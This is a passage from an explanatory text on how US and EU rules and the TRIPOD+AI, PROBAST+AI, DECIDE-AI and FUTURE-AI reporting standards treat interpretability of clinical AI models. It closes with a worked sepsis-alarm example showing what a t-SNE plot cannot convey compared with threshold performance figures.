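The federal health-IT office, ONC, has repealed the model card requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven others, one of them to eliminate the model cards. The final rule removed only 14 criteria, but Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it still eliminated the model cards. The rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect 60 days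 later, with a few parts following on 1 January 2027.

The repeal does not affect FDA's rules, so a sepsis alert remains a device. The loss matters most for tools that FDA does not regulate. Hospitals can still ask vendors for the same information in their contracts, and the 31 attributes are a good starting point. An embedding plot would be a poor replacement because it contains almost none of that information.

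### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it. Those rules require this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so most clinical prediction models sold in the EU will be high-risk. A company can combine the paperwork for both laws, and the same outside body can check compliance with both.

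Three articles bear on interpretability. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. They must also cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". The American principles also firmly require product information but make explanation conditional.

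Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid over-relying on it, and override it. The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" without naming any. An embedding plot would not help a doctor interpret a predicted risk of 71% or decide whether to override it, though a developer could argue that the plot is one of these tools.

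Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, but only for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes some health uses, such as emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, but a system isn't covered just because it is a medical device. A patient whose cancer treatment depended partly on a predicted risk would usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86, though other laws might provide one.

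According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices. A tool for emergency triage may fall into both groups, so its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

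In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. If the proposal becomes law, any duty to explain would have to come from the device rules, which currently emphasise safety, performance and instructions for use.

### Reporting and appraisal standards

Journals and reviewers use separate standards, which apply to published studies rather than products. TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline by Collins and colleagues, has 27 main items covering the data, predictors, analysis, fairness and performance. Authors should give enough detail for others to calculate predictions for new patients. No item requires an explanation method, but authors should specify the measures and plots they used to evaluate performance and give their reasons. An author who offers a t-SNE plot as evidence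 of performance should therefore be able to say what it adds to the AUROC.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge the quality of prediction studies and their risk of bias. Its questions fall under four headings: participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. A study can do well under all four even if nobody can explain its model, and an easily understood model does not make up for flaws such as having too few patients.

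DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small early trials in which clinicians use a system on real patients. Authors report how the system presented its output, how often users agreed with it and why they departed from its advice. An embedding plot displayed to clinicians would belong in that description, and the trial could show whether they misread it.

FUTURE-AI (2025) is the only one of the four that makes explainability a separate principle. It recommends that developers first work out with the intended users whether they need explanations and what kind, then evaluate whether the explanations are correct and how they affect users. It does not specify which explanation method to use.

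An embedding plot cannot meet any of these texts alone. The table sets out what each one concerns:

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Which claim it concerns | Names a method? | What an embedding plot could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency principles of the US, UK and Canada | Voluntary | Mostly none of the four (product information); reasons, when available | No | Support for the developer's search for bias |
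| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Mostly none of the four; any explanation shown to users needs testing | Heat maps, only as an example of a display option | The same |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Final, not binding | Use and reasons, besides product information | No | Almost nothing |
| US source attributes | Repeal takes effect at the end of the month | None of the four | No | Nothing |
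| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | For medical devices, from 2 August 2028 | Reasons, where applicable, besides product information | No | Support at most |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Covers Annex III uses only | Reasons, for a decision about a person | No | Nothing |
| TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI | In use | None of the four | No | Nothing beyond the performance figures |
| DECIDE-AI | In use | None of the four (how clinicians use the system) | No | Nothing, unless clinicians see the plot |
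| FUTURE-AI | In use | Whichever claim the users need | No | Support, if users need a map and it passes the tests |

The third column does not include separation by outcome, the claim these plots are most often used to support. Regulators want to know how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones, but they ask for it to be reported as sensitivity, specificity or AUROC.

### A sepsis model with only a plot in its file

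Suppose a company offers a hospital a neural network that warns of sepsis. To explain how the model works, the company's documentation includes only a t-SNE plot of 1,000 hospital stays, with the 50 sepsis stays in a red cluster on the right and the others in blue on the left. In the caption, the company calls the model interpretable.

In the United States, the plot does not change the model's legal status. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device, because the alarm supports a time-critical decision. The company would still need to follow the device rules even if it added the best explanation method available.

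The most urgent gap in the file is performance at the threshold where the alarm sounds. Here are two possible thresholds for the same network:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 85% | 95% |
| Septic patients flagged, out of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Septic patients missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms, out of 950 other patients | 143 | 48 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 22% | 39% |

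The threshold is applied after the hidden layer, so the plot is the same in both cases. The hospital cannot tell from the plot whether to expect 48 false alarms or 143, or whether the network will miss one in five septic patients or two in five.

The file also needs a list of inputs. If one of them were an order for antibiotics, it would help the network separate septic patients and make the plot look better, because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. It would also make the alarm less useful, because many warnings would concern patients whom doctors were already treating. A doctor could spot this problem within a minute in a list of inputs, but not in the plot. The list should include when the software reads each value and what it does if the lactate result is missing.

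The hospital also needs to know where the 1,000 stays came from, whether any of those patients were in the training data, how the developers defined sepsis, and how the network performed at hospitals that supplied no training data. It needs results for groups such as older patients and people with weak immune systems. The company should state the network's known limits and describe who should respond to an alarm and how.

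None of this explains an individual alarm. To do that, the display could list the measurements that contributed most to the patient's score, as identified by a method that has passed a deletion test on this network. The company would then have to test the display, including on false alarms, with the nurses and doctors who will use it.

The file should end with a plan for checking the model after installation. In the FDA's sample summary, each hospital first tries the model for a month on some of its own patients. The software then recalculates performance every six months and alerts the hospital and the company if the results fall outside the expected range. For example, this would catch a decline in performance after a laboratory changed its lactate test, which a plot made before the sale could not show.

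The company can still use the plot to decide what to test. If recolouring it showed that most of the red cluster came from one intensive-care unit, the company would know to test the model separately on general-ward patients, and the hospital would want to see those results before switching the alarm on.
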